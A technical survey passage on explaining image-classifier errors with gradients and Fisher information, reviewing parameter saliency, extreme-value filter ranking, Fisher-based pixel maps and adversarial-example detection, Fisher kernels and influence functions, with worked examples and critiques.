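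If the label is wrong, the salient filters may be working correctly. One of the paper's examples is a photograph labelled "passenger car" that the network classified as "locomotive". Levin and colleagues consider the network's answer better.

On average, standardised saliency is higher for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Levin and colleagues take this as evidence that salient filters are malfunctioning. But a wrong answer means large residuals, which enlarge the gradients throughout the network, just as confident mistakes inflate the empirical Fisher, so the difference would appear even if no particular filter were malfunctioning.

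### Switching filters off

To test the ranking, Levin and colleagues took every image in the ImageNet validation set that ResNet-50 misclassified, more than 10,000. For each image, they set the weights of the most salient filters to zero, along with the biases of the batch-normalisation layers that follow them, and ran the image through the network again. For comparison, they did the same with random filters and with the least salient ones.

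Removing the 100 most salient filters, about 0.4% of the total, cut confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%. Removing 100 random filters cut it by about 7%, and removing the least salient had no effect. Confidence in the correct class changed much less. It rose by at most about 1.5%, peaking when about 20 filters were removed, and then declined. Because the probabilities sum to 1, most of the confidence that the wrong class lost must have gone to other wrong classes.

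The share of images that the network now classified correctly peaked at 12%, with about 30 filters removed. Removing random filters corrected images more slowly and, up to 100 filters, never did better than removing salient ones. Even removing the least salient filters corrected some images.

This test doesn't match the score very well, because it moves every weight in the filter all the way to zero instead of changing it slightly. The matching first-order estimate is the gradient-times-weight product from pruning, with its sign kept:

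$$\Delta L\approx-\sum_{i\in k}g_iw_i,$$

where the sum includes the batch-normalisation bias. Three imaginary filters with one weight each show how far this estimate can diverge from saliency:

| Filter | Weight | Gradient | Saliency | Estimated change in loss on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 2 | 2 | $-0.02$ |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $-0.5$ |
| C | $-1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | $+0.5$ |

Filter A is the most salient, but removing it has almost no effect. B and C are equally salient, although removing B helps and removing C hurts. To correct mistakes by deleting filters, one would look for large positive values of $\sum g_iw_i$, a score that Levin and colleagues' comparison does not include. Even this score would be a rough guide to deleting 30 filters at once, because it ignores curvature and interactions.

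Another check by Levin and colleagues supports the idea that the score describes small changes. On 100 images, they searched directly for the small parameter change that most reduced or increased the loss. When the size of the change was tightly limited, the resulting profiles had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the gradient profiles and shared 95% of their top 100 filters. With looser limits, they gradually diverged from the gradient profiles.

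Removing salient filters worked better than removing random ones because salient filters are more likely to affect the prediction. A large gradient usually means that the filter is active on the image and that its output affects the answer, so deleting it is likely to disturb the prediction. When the network is wrong, this disturbance tends to lower its confidence in the wrong class it ranked first. Sometimes the correct class was a close second and takes over.

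Two further results fit this explanation. When Levin and colleagues removed salient filters for correctly classified images, confidence in the correct class fell. When they added small random noise to the salient filters for misclassified images, the effect was similar to removing those filters, even though random noise is as likely to push a weight in the wrong direction as in the right one.

The random filters are also a weak comparison because they come from the whole network. Wang and Sato (2023), in *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory*, found that 73.6% of the 25 most salient filters were in ResNet-50's last group of layers, which holds about 41% of the filters. Part of the salient filters' advantage over random ones may therefore come from being in later layers. Drawing the random filters from the same layers as the salient ones would rule this out.

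The 12% figure shows that changing a tiny fraction of the network is enough to correct some mistakes, and that gradients help find a suitable fraction. It does not show that salient filters caused 12% of the errors, since deleting random filters also corrects some images. Nor does it show that the other 88% had other causes, since a filter may contribute to a mistake but also be needed for the right answer, so that deleting it does not correct the mistake. Levin and colleagues make a similar point when they call pruning a blunt instrument.

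### Images with similar profiles

If the same filters cause two mistakes, the two images should have similar saliency profiles. Levin and colleagues compared profiles by cosine similarity and found that the nearest neighbours of a misclassified image were mostly other mistakes between the same two classes, in either direction. For example, the neighbours of a Great Pyrenees mistaken for a kuvasz (both are large white dogs) were other Great Pyrenees mistaken for kuvaszes, or the reverse. One cluster contained beagles and basset hounds that were photographed from above or whose legs were out of sight, and leg length is one of the main differences between the breeds. In another network, VGG-19, profiles from the early layers matched images with similar colours, while those from later layers matched images with more abstract similarities.

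The residuals explain part of this. If the network confuses the same two classes on two images, the same two logits have large residuals. Swapping the true and predicted classes reverses the signs of these residuals, but the profile uses absolute values, so the signs don't affect it. The labels used to compute the profiles therefore already contain information about which classes the network confused. The hidden legs are more interesting because the labels contain no information about them, but there are only a few such examples.

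In a larger count, Levin and colleagues searched among 10,000 correctly classified and 10,000 misclassified images. Of the ten nearest neighbours of a correctly classified image, 89.0% were also correctly classified, while only 10.8% of a misclassified image's neighbours were. Again, the size of the gradients may explain much of this difference. When the network is confidently right, every $\bar s_k$ is close to zero, so $\hat s_k$ is close to $-\mu_k/\sigma_k$ and all such images have nearly the same profile, whatever they show.

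### Fine-tuning on one image

Fine-tuning suits the score better than deletion does, because it changes the parameters only slightly. Levin and colleagues took a single gradient step on one misclassified image at a time, updating no more than about 1% of the filters. Updating the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected the prediction as often as updating the whole network. Wang and Sato found that updating 25 filters corrected about half of the misclassified images.

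This result follows almost directly from the definition of the gradient. A step of length $\delta$ down the gradient, restricted to a set of filters $F$, changes the loss by about

$$-\delta\,\lVert g_F\rVert,$$

where $g_F$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to those filters. Levin and colleagues scaled the steps for random and least salient filters to match the steps for salient ones, which is fairer than using the raw gradients. But for steps of equal length, the filters with the largest gradients still reduce the loss most. The published paper accordingly describes this part of the experiment as a sanity check.

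The effect on other images is more informative. For each fine-tuned image, Levin and colleagues found its ten nearest neighbours among the misclassified images in ImageNet-v2, a test set that other researchers collected separately. Tuning the salient filters corrected more of these neighbours than tuning random or least salient filters, and it raised confidence in their true classes more. They report the gains only as plots, with scales that end at about 30% for corrected neighbours and 16% for the rise in confidence, so most neighbours were still misclassified.

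One likely reason is that some neighbours involve the opposite mistake. A step that favours "Great Pyrenees" over "kuvasz" will tend to worsen the prediction for a kuvasz that the network took for a Great Pyrenees. The search also left out correctly classified images, so it could not measure any damage to them. Levin and colleagues say that their fine-tuning introduced new errors.

### From salient filters back to pixels

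A list of filter numbers means little to a person, so Levin and colleagues also map the salient filters back to the image. They choose a set $F$ of filters, usually the ten most salient, and make a copy $s'_F$ of the profile in which the scores of those ten are 100 times larger. They then compute how the cosine distance $D_C$ between the real profile and this exaggerated one would change with each pixel:

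$$M_F=\left|\nabla_x D_C\big(\hat s(x,y),\,s'_F\big)\right|.$$

The profile is made of gradients, so this requires differentiating twice, first with respect to the parameters and then with respect to the pixels. A large value marks a pixel where a small change would make the chosen filters stand out more or less from the rest.

In the shark photograph, the map highlighted a seal and a boat. Levin and colleagues covered parts of the picture to see whether these objects had misled the network:

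| Image | "Great white shark" | "Killer whale" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.07% | 78.36% |
| Seal covered | 11.83% | 53.47% |
| Seal and boat covered | 43.93% | 24.24% |
| Larger salient area covered | 58.73% | 12.88% |

Covering the seal alone did not correct the answer, so the network was not simply mistaking the seal for a killer whale. Covering parts of the picture that the map did not highlight made the mistake worse. When Levin and colleagues pasted the seal and boat into 40 other pictures of great white sharks, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. They suggest that the network associates killer whales with sea creatures near man-made structures, because ImageNet's pictures of killer whales often include structures that look like the boat.

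These experiments alter the image, and they make a good case that the seal and boat contributed to the mistake. The role of the ten filters is less clear. Their saliency fell by up to 80% as the masks grew, which Levin and colleagues take as confirmation that the highlighted regions drive the filters' saliency. But the killer-whale residual also fell, from 0.78 to 0.13, and that alone would shrink gradients across the network. Showing that the regions matter to these ten filters in particular would require a comparison with other filters.

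For a broader test, a ResNet-50 was trained on half of the ImageNet training set. The test used images from the other half that the network misclassified and that had a box marking the main object. Covering the most salient pixels outside the box raised confidence in the correct class and lowered confidence in the wrong one, both with $p<0.05$. Covering the same number of random pixels outside the box had no significant effect ($p=0.854$ and $p=0.695$). The map therefore finds misleading background better than chance, although the $p$-values don't measure how much covering it helps.

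### Ranking filters by rarity

Wang and Sato object to the standardisation step. It is meant to find filters whose gradients are unusual for this image, but a standardised score of 4 may be rarer for one filter than for another. They prove that ranking by standardised score matches ranking by rarity if each filter's saliency follows a normal distribution. The same holds for any other shape that all the filters share. In practice the distributions differ, and some may have heavy tails, meaning that very large values are fairly common. The chance of a value more than three standard deviations above the mean is about 0.1% under a normal distribution, but 1.8% under an exponential one.

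Their replacement estimates the rarity directly with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the risk of once-in-a-century floods. For each filter they set a threshold $T$ that its saliency exceeds on 10% of the validation images. A theorem states that for a large class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This has a scale $\alpha$ and a shape $\beta$, which Wang and Sato fit to each filter. The chance that the filter's saliency exceeds $T+x$ is then about

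$$0.1\left(1+\frac{\beta x}{\alpha}\right)^{-1/\beta},$$

or $0.1\,e^{-x/\alpha}$ if $\beta=0$. The filters with the smallest probabilities come first. If the saliency exceeds the threshold by $2\alpha$, the probability is 1.35% for $\beta=0$ and 2.5% for $\beta=0.5$, so the same excess is less remarkable in a filter with a heavier tail.

On ImageNet, the new ranking did about as well as the old one, both in deleting filters and in fine-tuning them. Wang and Sato also tried a much simpler method, which did 5 to 10% better than both rankings on every measure. They fine-tuned the filters with the largest gradients in the last group of layers, without any standardisation or tail probabilities. This suggests that a method can do well on the ImageNet fine-tuning test by choosing filters that are easy to adjust, which need not be the filters that caused the wrong prediction.

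They therefore looked for a case where the early layers had to be at fault. They trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST's plain handwritten digits and tested it on SVHN's colour photographs of house numbers. A network that has seen only MNIST is unlikely to extract the right features from such photographs. Fine-tuning the last group of layers now changed almost nothing. The extreme-value ranking lowered confidence in the wrong class by up to 6%, against 2% for the standardised one. This favours the new ranking, but neither effect is large.

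The top filters in the two rankings come from very different parts of the network. The table shows the percentage of top filters (the top 25 for ImageNet and the top 20 for SVHN) in each group of layers, next to that group's share of all filters.

| Layer group | ResNet-50: all filters | ImageNet: standardised | ImageNet: extreme-value | ResNet-18: all filters | SVHN: standardised | SVHN: extreme-value |
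|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Second | 5.1 | 0.6 | 24.8 | 6.6 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Third | 13.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 19.8 |
| Fourth | 40.6 | 24.2 | 15.1 | 26.2 | 2.5 | 31.0 |
| Last | 40.6 | 73.6 | 50.8 | 52.5 | 96.0 | 40.0 |

Wang and Sato conclude that standardising is biased towards late layers. They think this is because gradients vary more in early layers, so dividing by the standard deviation lowers the scores there. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying all of a filter's gradients by 10 leaves its standardised scores unchanged. The gradient distributions must also differ in shape between early and late layers. A late filter that responds to only a few kinds of object, for instance, would have tiny gradients on most images and very large standardised scores on the rest.

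The extreme-value ranking may have a bias of its own. On ImageNet, 7.2% of its top filters came from the first layer, which has 0.3% of all filters. Nobody knows which filters caused these mistakes, so the table can't show which ranking is more accurate.

### Repairs guided by gradients

In a small experiment in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, Pasichnyk (2026) divided a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 into seven groups of layers and measured the size of each group's loss gradient on the test images the network got wrong. An earlier version of the paper had claimed that the three groups with the largest gradients were the ones to retrain. Pasichnyk then retrained all 35 possible sets of three groups, each time starting from the same network, which made 453 errors. The set chosen by gradient removed a net 7 errors and ranked 11th, not significantly better than a random pick ($p=0.31$).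 The best set removed 18, and the worst added 20.

The ranking had some value. Sets that included the group with the largest gradient removed 6.2 errors on average, while the others added 1.4. The most harmful sets consisted mostly of groups with small gradients. But the method in this experiment was coarser than Levin and colleagues', because it used whole groups of layers instead of filters, covered many mistakes instead of one, and skipped standardisation. The differences are also tiny, since all 35 results lie within about 0.2 percentage points of the original accuracy.

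Other methods that use gradients to choose which weights to repair add further information. To correct unfair predictions, *FairFLRep* (2025) combines each weight's loss gradient with a measure of its influence on the final output. *Set You Straight* (2025) uses gradients to find the weights in an image generator that produce an unwanted concept. The selected weights changed with the prompt and the random seed, so the method keeps only those that appear in every one of many maps. The selection stabilized after about 100 maps, which is a reason for caution when interpreting the profile of a single image. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) instead trains a second network to choose which parameters to edit, and its corrections carried over to similar images.

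Knowing where an error arises may not be enough to predict whether a repair will work. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) used methods other than gradient saliency to locate the source of sign errors that five language models made in mathematics. Intervening there corrected up to 93% of new errors in four models, but the localisation results did not indicate which model would be the exception.

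## Can Fisher information trace a prediction to the input or the training data?

Fisher information can help trace a prediction to either the input or the training data, but the two tasks use different derivatives. To trace a prediction to the input, researchers measure how each pixel affects the predictions or the predictions' sensitivity to the parameters. To trace it to the training data, they compare the parameter gradients of the test example with those of the training examples.

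### Pixels that change the Fisher information

Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, wanted to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. They take the Fisher matrix $F_x$ for a single image and measure it along one parameter direction,

$$v=\lambda\,\nabla_\theta\log p(\hat y\mid x,\theta),$$

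where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $\lambda$ the learning rate. Changing the parameters by $v$ amounts to one training step on the image, with the network's own answer as the label. By the KL formula, $\tfrac12v^\top F_xv$ estimates how far that step would move the predictions. Martin and Elster expect large values for unusual images, since the trained parameters suit them less well.

To find out which pixels matter, they imagine adding a little random noise to one pixel at a time. Let $a_c$ be the rate at which the probability of class $c$ changes along $v$, and $b_c$ the same rate for its log-probability. The sum $\sum_c a_cb_c$ then equals $v^\top F_xv$. Holding $v$ fixed, they give pixel $i$ the score

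$$S_i=\sum_c\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial b_c}{\partial x_i},$$

which they call the Fisher information sensitivity.

This score requires differentiating first with respect to the parameters and then with respect to the pixels, as do the pixel maps that Levin and colleagues derived from salient filters. Martin and Elster avoid the nested derivative by moving the parameters a tiny distance along $v$, running the network again and taking the difference between the outputs. One backward pass then gives the scores for all pixels. They can also merge all the classes except the predicted one, which leaves only two terms in the sum.

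The formula does not fully capture the effect of noise, because Martin and Elster leave out part of the second derivative of a product, the terms containing the second derivatives of its factors. In the two-weight logistic regression, with $w=(2,-1)$ and $x=(1,2)$, both classes have probability 0.5. Taking class 1 as the prediction and $\lambda=1$ gives $v=(0.5,1)$ and scores of 0.0625 for the first input and 0.25 for the second. But noise with a small standard deviation $\epsilon$ lowers the Fisher information along $v$, by about $1.5\epsilon^2$ in the first input and $0.14\epsilon^2$ in the second, so the omitted terms reverse both the sign and the ranking. It is safer to read the score as a measure of how strongly each pixel affects the network's response to the step $v$.

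### Detecting altered images

Martin and Elster tested their measures on the datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fruits-360, which has photographs of 116 kinds of fruit and vegetables. The last two columns of the table give the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image has a higher Fisher value than a randomly chosen original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The trace is the sum of the diagonal Fisher values of all parameters.

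| Dataset | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, attacked images | Detection by trace | Detection by $v^\top F_xv$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% | 52.5% | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.2% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Fruits-360 | 98.7% | 12.8% | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Measuring along a single direction $v$ works almost as well as using the trace. If we merge the classes into two, $F_x$ has only one non-zero eigenvalue, and $v$ is parallel to its eigenvector. The two measures are then identical once $v$ is scaled to length 1.

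The Fisher value might do well here because the network is less confident on attacked images, which raises the factor $p(1-p)$. Martin and Elster compared their results with those published for other detectors, but not with the network's confidence on the same images, so it is unclear how much the Fisher matrix adds to confidence alone.

The pixel maps give some idea of what the network responded to. On MNIST, the scores were so much larger for attacked images that the map of the original was barely visible on the same colour scale. With separate colour scales, the map of an original image covered the digit, while the map of its attacked version covered only part of the digit. The highlighted pixels did not closely match those the attack had changed. In one CIFAR-10 example, the network classified an attacked image of an airplane as a bird, and the map mostly marked the end of the airplane.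 In a Fruits-360 example, white grapes were classified as a banana, and the map marked curved shapes.

These readings are plausible, but Martin and Elster based them on a few examples, which they interpreted by eye. Unlike Levin and colleagues with the seal and boat, they did not cover the highlighted areas to see whether the network's answer changed.

### Differentiating by pixels alone

Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, keep the parameters fixed and ask how the predictions change with the image. Their matrix has the same form as $F_x$, with pixel gradients in place of parameter gradients:

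$$D_x=\sum_c p_c\,h_ch_c^\top,\qquad h_c=\nabla_x\log p_c.$$

If the image changes by a small amount $\delta$, the predictions move by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\delta^\top D_x\delta$. The eigenvector of $D_x$ with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which a change of a given length moves the predictions most. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) used this eigenvector to construct adversarial examples in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*. Researchers have also applied the construction of $D_x$ to a network's hidden activations.

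The two-weight example shows how different this is from Fisher information sensitivity. Its matrix is

$$D_x=0.25\,ww^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\-0.5&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first input is four times as important as the second according to the diagonal of $D_x$, but only a quarter as important according to Martin and Elster's score. The diagonal depends on the weights, $2$ and $-1$. In this example, the score depends on $v$, which is proportional to the input values, 1 and 2.

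### Why so few directions matter

The matrix $D_x$ has one row and column per pixel, but its rank is at most $C-1$, where $C$ is the number of classes. As with the parameter gradients, the weighted sum $\sum_cp_ch_c$ is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Any one of the $C$ gradients can therefore be computed from the others, so at most $C-1$ are independent. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) uses this argument. *The Geometry of Manifold Learning* (Novelli, Tron and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit from the fact that the softmax depends only on differences between logits.

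With two classes, only one direction remains. Let $s=z_1-z_2$ be the difference between the logits. The two gradients are $h_1=p_2\nabla_xs$ and $h_2=-p_1\nabla_xs$, and therefore

$$D_x=(p_1p_2^2+p_2p_1^2)\,\nabla_xs\,\nabla_xs^\top=p_1p_2\,\nabla_xs\,\nabla_xs^\top.$$

The direction matches that of the ordinary pixel gradient of the logit difference. The Fisher matrix adds only the factor $p_1p_2$, which is the same for every pixel.

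The low rank also makes the matrix manageable. A greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 inputs, so $D_x$ has about 4.3 billion entries. Sengupta and Anastasio instead put the vectors $\sqrt{p_c}\,h_c$ side by side in a matrix $A$ with $C$ columns, so that $D_x=AA^\top$, and find the eigenvectors of the much smaller matrix $K=A^\top A$. For three classes, $K$ has nine entries. If $Kq=\lambda q$, then

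$$D_x(Aq)=A(A^\top A)q=\lambda(Aq),$$

so $Aq$ is an eigenvector of $D_x$ with the same eigenvalue. When $q$ has length 1, dividing $Aq$ by $\sqrt\lambda$ gives it length 1 too. The main cost is one backward pass per class.

### Splitting an image in two

Sengupta and Anastasio use the leading eigenvectors to split an image into two parts. They keep just enough eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_m$ to account for a chosen share of the sum of the eigenvalues, and project the image onto them:

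$$x_{\text{sens}}=\sum_{i=1}^m(u_i^\top x)\,u_i,\qquad x_{\text{comp}}=x-x_{\text{sens}}.$$

The first part lies in the directions to which the predictions are most sensitive, and the second contains everything else.

With two classes, $x_{\text{sens}}$ is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by a single number, so it ranks the pixels as the plain gradient does unless that number is zero. In the two-weight example it is zero, because $w^\top x=2-2=0$. The sensitive part of the input vanishes even though a small change to the input could switch the prediction to either class. The size of $x_{\text{sens}}$ depends on how much of the image lies along the sensitive direction, so it doesn't measure how sensitive the network is.

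Sengupta and Anastasio tested the method on three medical tasks: classifying retinal scans as normal or as showing either of two abnormalities, detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and detecting an artificial spot added to brain scans. They trained a VGG16 and a ResNet18 from ten random starting points on each task. Precision and recall were between 0.96 and 0.98 for the retinal and brain scans, but only 0.77 to 0.80 for the X-rays.

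The brain scans are the clearest check because the position of the spot is known. In examples from a small three-layer network, the sensitive part was concentrated near the spot, and the other part was mostly background. On X-rays, VGG16 and ResNet18 performed about equally well, but VGG16's sensitive part was concentrated near the edges of the heart, while ResNet18's was more spread out.

In a broader test, Sengupta and Anastasio replaced 1%, 2% or 3% of each image's pixels with random noise. They chose either the pixels with the largest values in the sensitive part or those with the smallest values in the other part. They then divided the F1 score for the second choice by the F1 score for the first, where F1 combines precision and recall. This ratio was higher for their method than for six established heat-map methods, for every network and task. They report the ratios only as a plot.

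This result has two weaknesses. The six other methods don't include the plain gradient, which would rank the sensitive pixels exactly as the Fisher method does on two-class tasks. The control pixels were also chosen differently: they were the lowest-ranked pixels in the same heat map for the other six methods, but the pixels with the smallest values in $x_{\text{comp}}$ for the Fisher method. If $x_{\text{sens}}$ is small compared with the image, as is likely with so few directions, the Fisher controls are mostly pixels whose values were already close to zero. Changing them may do little harm whether or not the map is good.

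Sengupta and Anastasio also compared the maps of each image before and after an adversarial attack. For the sensitive part, the correlation between the two maps was close to zero on retinal scans and X-rays, lower than for any other method compared. The low correlation could mean that the map follows changes in the network's decision or that it is unstable. They warn that a low correlation is not evidence of a faithful explanation.

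They similarly warn that the method as a whole describes tiny changes around one image and does not rank the image's features by meaning or causal importance. A pixel in a diseased area can belong to $x_{\text{comp}}$. For larger changes, the effect also depends on their sign and on how close the image is to a decision boundary. Novelli and colleagues prove that in typical ReLU networks the sensitive directions do not vary smoothly from one input to another, which is a further reason not to extend one image's result to its neighbours.

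In *Model-centric Data Manifold*, Grementieri and Fioresi (2021) moved MNIST images along directions in which the input Fisher matrix is zero. The digits soon became too noisy for a person to read, but the network still classified them with high confidence.

### Comparing examples by their gradients

Pixel maps show what a network responds to, but not which training examples taught it that response. Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, look for those examples with a similarity measure from the 1990s. For two labelled examples $a$ and $b$, the Fisher kernel is

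$$k(a,b)=u_a^\top F^{-1}u_b,$$

where $u_a$ is the parameter gradient of the log-probability of $a$'s label. Without $F^{-1}$, the product would be positive whenever a small step that makes one label more likely also makes the other more likely. Two pictures that look alike but have opposite labels can therefore have a negative similarity.

The inverse Fisher matrix gives less weight to directions to which the predictions on the whole dataset are sensitive. It also removes the problem of scale, because rescaling a ReLU unit changes the gradients and the Fisher matrix in ways that cancel in the kernel. Many users of the kernel leave $F^{-1}$ out to save computation. Khanna and colleagues kept it because leaving it out made a significant difference to their results.

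To see its effect, suppose a logistic regression has 100 training inputs, of which 90 are $(1,0)$ and 10 are $(0,1)$, and half of each kind have label 1. Training sets both weights to zero, so every predicted probability is 0.5, and the Fisher matrix has diagonal entries 0.225 and 0.025. For two examples of the same kind with label 1, the plain product of gradients is 0.25 whether the kind is common or rare, but the Fisher kernel is 1.11 for the common pair and 10 for the rare pair. A rare example has fewer others like it, so it has more influence on the model's predictions for inputs of its kind.

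### From similarity to influence

Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, turn this idea into a prediction about retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used them to find the training examples most responsible for a neural network's prediction. Suppose we give training example $a$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the loss. The trained parameters then move until the gradient is zero again, which requires

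$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L_a.$$

Removing one of $N$ examples corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/N$, so the loss on a test example $t$ changes by about

$$\Delta L_t\approx\frac1N\nabla L_t^\top H^{-1}\nabla L_a.$$

If the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix, this is $k(a,t)/N$. In the example with 100 inputs, removing a rare input with label 1 should raise the loss on a similar test input by $10/100=0.1$. Retraining without it raises the loss by 0.118. For the common kind, the estimate is 0.0111 and retraining gives 0.0113.

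Khanna and colleagues extend the method from single examples to sets. Let $z_i$ be training example $i$'s average similarity to the test predictions they want to explain. For a set $S$ of training examples, they compute

$$z_S^\top K_S^{-1}z_S,$$

where $K_S$ holds the similarities within the set. They build the set one example at a time, always adding the one that raises this number most. The inverse of $K_S$ prevents repetition, because a near copy of an example already in the set adds almost nothing.

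Khanna and colleagues present Koh and Liang's method as the special case of theirs with one test example and one selected training example, but the two methods don't always select the same example. For a training example $a$ and a test example $t$, Khanna and colleagues' formula becomes $k(a,t)^2/k(a,a)$, whereas the influence function ranks by $k(a,t)$. Squaring removes the sign, which distinguishes training examples that helped the prediction from those that harmed it. Dividing by $k(a,a)$ lowers the rank of examples with large gradients, such as outliers. Khanna and colleagues also say that the influence function matches the kernel without $F^{-1}$, but the inverse Hessian in the influence function corresponds to the full kernel.

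### Removing and correcting training examples

Khanna and colleagues first applied their method to the 4s and 9s that an MNIST network had misclassified. They selected the 300 training images most responsible for these errors and retrained the network without some of them. Accuracy improved as they removed up to 200 images but got worse at 300, while removing random images generally lowered it. Many of the selected digits were badly written, but removing 50 that they had picked by hand as badly formed helped less than removing the top 200.

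Retraining makes this a more direct test than comparing maps, but the evidence is limited. The original network was 98.89% accurate on the 4s and 9s, so it made only about 22 errors among roughly 2,000 test images. Khanna and colleagues also measured the improvement on the same test set they used to choose which images to remove.

For a second test, they used 4,137 emails labelled as spam or not spam. They set aside 500 with correct labels and flipped 20% of the other labels. They then selected the training emails most responsible for errors on those 500, and fixed any selected label that was wrong. This found more flipped labels than Koh and Liang's method for the same number of emails checked, and gave higher accuracy on separate test emails. Koh and Liang's method ranked each email by its influence on its own loss, so part of the advantage may come from using errors on correctly labelled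 emails to guide the search.

They also used the kernel to choose small training sets for logistic regression on two larger datasets. Models trained on these sets predicted test data better than models trained on random samples of the same size, or on sets chosen by an established method for summarising data. The kernel can therefore find representative examples, but this is a different task from explaining a particular prediction.

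### Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix

Khanna and colleagues argue that influence functions don't need second derivatives because the Fisher matrix can replace the Hessian. This is exact only if the residual part of the Hessian vanishes. Lev and Wilson (2026), in *Influence Estimation in Statistical Models Using the Fisher Information Matrix*, analyse how accurate the replacement is in other cases. An earlier version of their work, *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (Lev and Wilson, 2024), bounds the distance between the estimated parameters after removing one of $n$ examples and the parameters that retraining would give. In simplified form, the bound is

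$$\frac{A}{n^2}+\frac{B}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n\lVert r_j\rVert.$$

Here $r_j$ is the vector of residuals on training example $j$, and $A$ and $B$ depend on the removed example's gradient and on how curved and how smooth the loss is. With $A$ and $B$ fixed, the first term shrinks quickly as the dataset grows. The second term comes from replacing the Hessian and is proportional to the average residual, so more data doesn't reduce it unless the network also fits its training examples well.

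The bound assumes that the loss on each example curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Even logistic regression with many weights meets this condition only if the loss includes a penalty on large weights, because a single example leaves most directions flat. Deep networks do not meet it in general. Lev and Wilson argue that similar conditions are likely to hold close to the trained parameters, and otherwise rely on experiments.

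In their most demanding test, they estimated how well a network would do on new data by estimating the effect of leaving out about 20% of the training data, without retraining. They repeated this for five different parts of the data. The network predicted incomes from census data, had 30,000 hidden units and used almost no penalty on large weights. The Fisher estimates followed the measured test loss during training, while the Hessian estimates were unstable and gave invalid values. Inverting a Hessian with almost no curvature in some directions greatly magnifies small errors. The Fisher estimates also took about half as long, since they need only first derivatives of the network.

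Lev and Wilson used a subset of CIFAR-10 with airplanes and cars, and traced the 30 test images with the highest loss to the training set. The Fisher and Hessian versions picked out the same influential images, for both a ResNet18 and a smaller network, and their scores differed by less than 20% of the largest score. This supports using the Fisher matrix as a substitute for the Hessian that takes less computation, but it doesn't show that either version predicts the effect of retraining. *How Many Trained Neural Networks Are Needed for Influence Estimation* reports that earlier work found that first-order influence estimates disagreed with the results of retraining.

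### What each method holds fixed

The four methods hold different things fixed and differentiate different quantities, so their results are not interchangeable.

| Method | Holds fixed | Differentiates |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information sensitivity | The trained parameters and the direction $v$ | The predictions, first by the parameters along $v$ and then by each pixel |
| Input-dependent Fisher matrix | All parameters | The log-probability of every class, by the pixels |
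| Fisher kernel | The trained parameters, the inputs and their labels | The log-probability of each example's label, by the parameters |
| Influence function | The inputs, their labels and the weights of all other training examples | The test loss after retraining, by the weight of one training example |

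## Do directions in parameter space explain more than single weights?

Scores for single weights can't show what happens when several weights change together. In the two-weight logistic regression with $w=(2,-1)$ and $x=(1,2)$, the separate scores add up to a predicted loss increase of 1, but removing both weights leaves the loss unchanged. The full formula, $\tfrac12d^\top Fd$, gives the correct change, zero, because it includes the off-diagonal entry of $F$.

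Off-diagonal entries can also make a joint change raise the loss by more than the separate changes would in total. Doubling the second weight raises the loss by 0.434, the same as removing the first. Doing both moves the logit to $-4$ and raises the loss by 1.325, more than the two separate increases combined (0.868).

### Steep and flat directions

An eigenvector of the Fisher matrix is a direction $v$ for which $Fv$ equals $v$ times a number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors $v_i$ of a Fisher matrix can be chosen at right angles to one another and with length 1. If a change $d$ moves the parameters by $c_i$ along each $v_i$, the formula becomes

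$$\tfrac12d^\top Fd=\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_ic_i^2.$$

The quadratic formula has no cross terms between different eigenvectors, so the effects of moving along them add up as long as the formula holds. Directions with large eigenvalues are steep and those with small ones are flat.

In the two-weight example, the direction $(1,2)$ has eigenvalue 1.25 and the direction $(2,-1)$ has eigenvalue 0. The steep direction is parallel to the input because moving the weights along it changes the logit fastest. The trained weights lie along the flat direction, so setting both to zero has no effect.

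We can also write a Fisher pruning score for an eigenvector $v_i$. Removing the part of the weight vector $w$ along $v_i$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda_i(v_i^\top w)^2$. In the example, this score is zero for both directions, because the flat one has no curvature and the weights have no component along the steep one. So a direction can be steep even if the network doesn't currently use it.

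A flat direction is flat only for the data used to compute the Fisher matrix. For the new input $(1,0)$, removing both weights lowers the logit from 2 to 0.

### How K-FAC works

The full Fisher matrix of a large network is too big to store, so researchers who want its eigenvectors need an approximation. Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced K-FAC in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* to speed up training. It approximates the interactions between all the weights in a layer.

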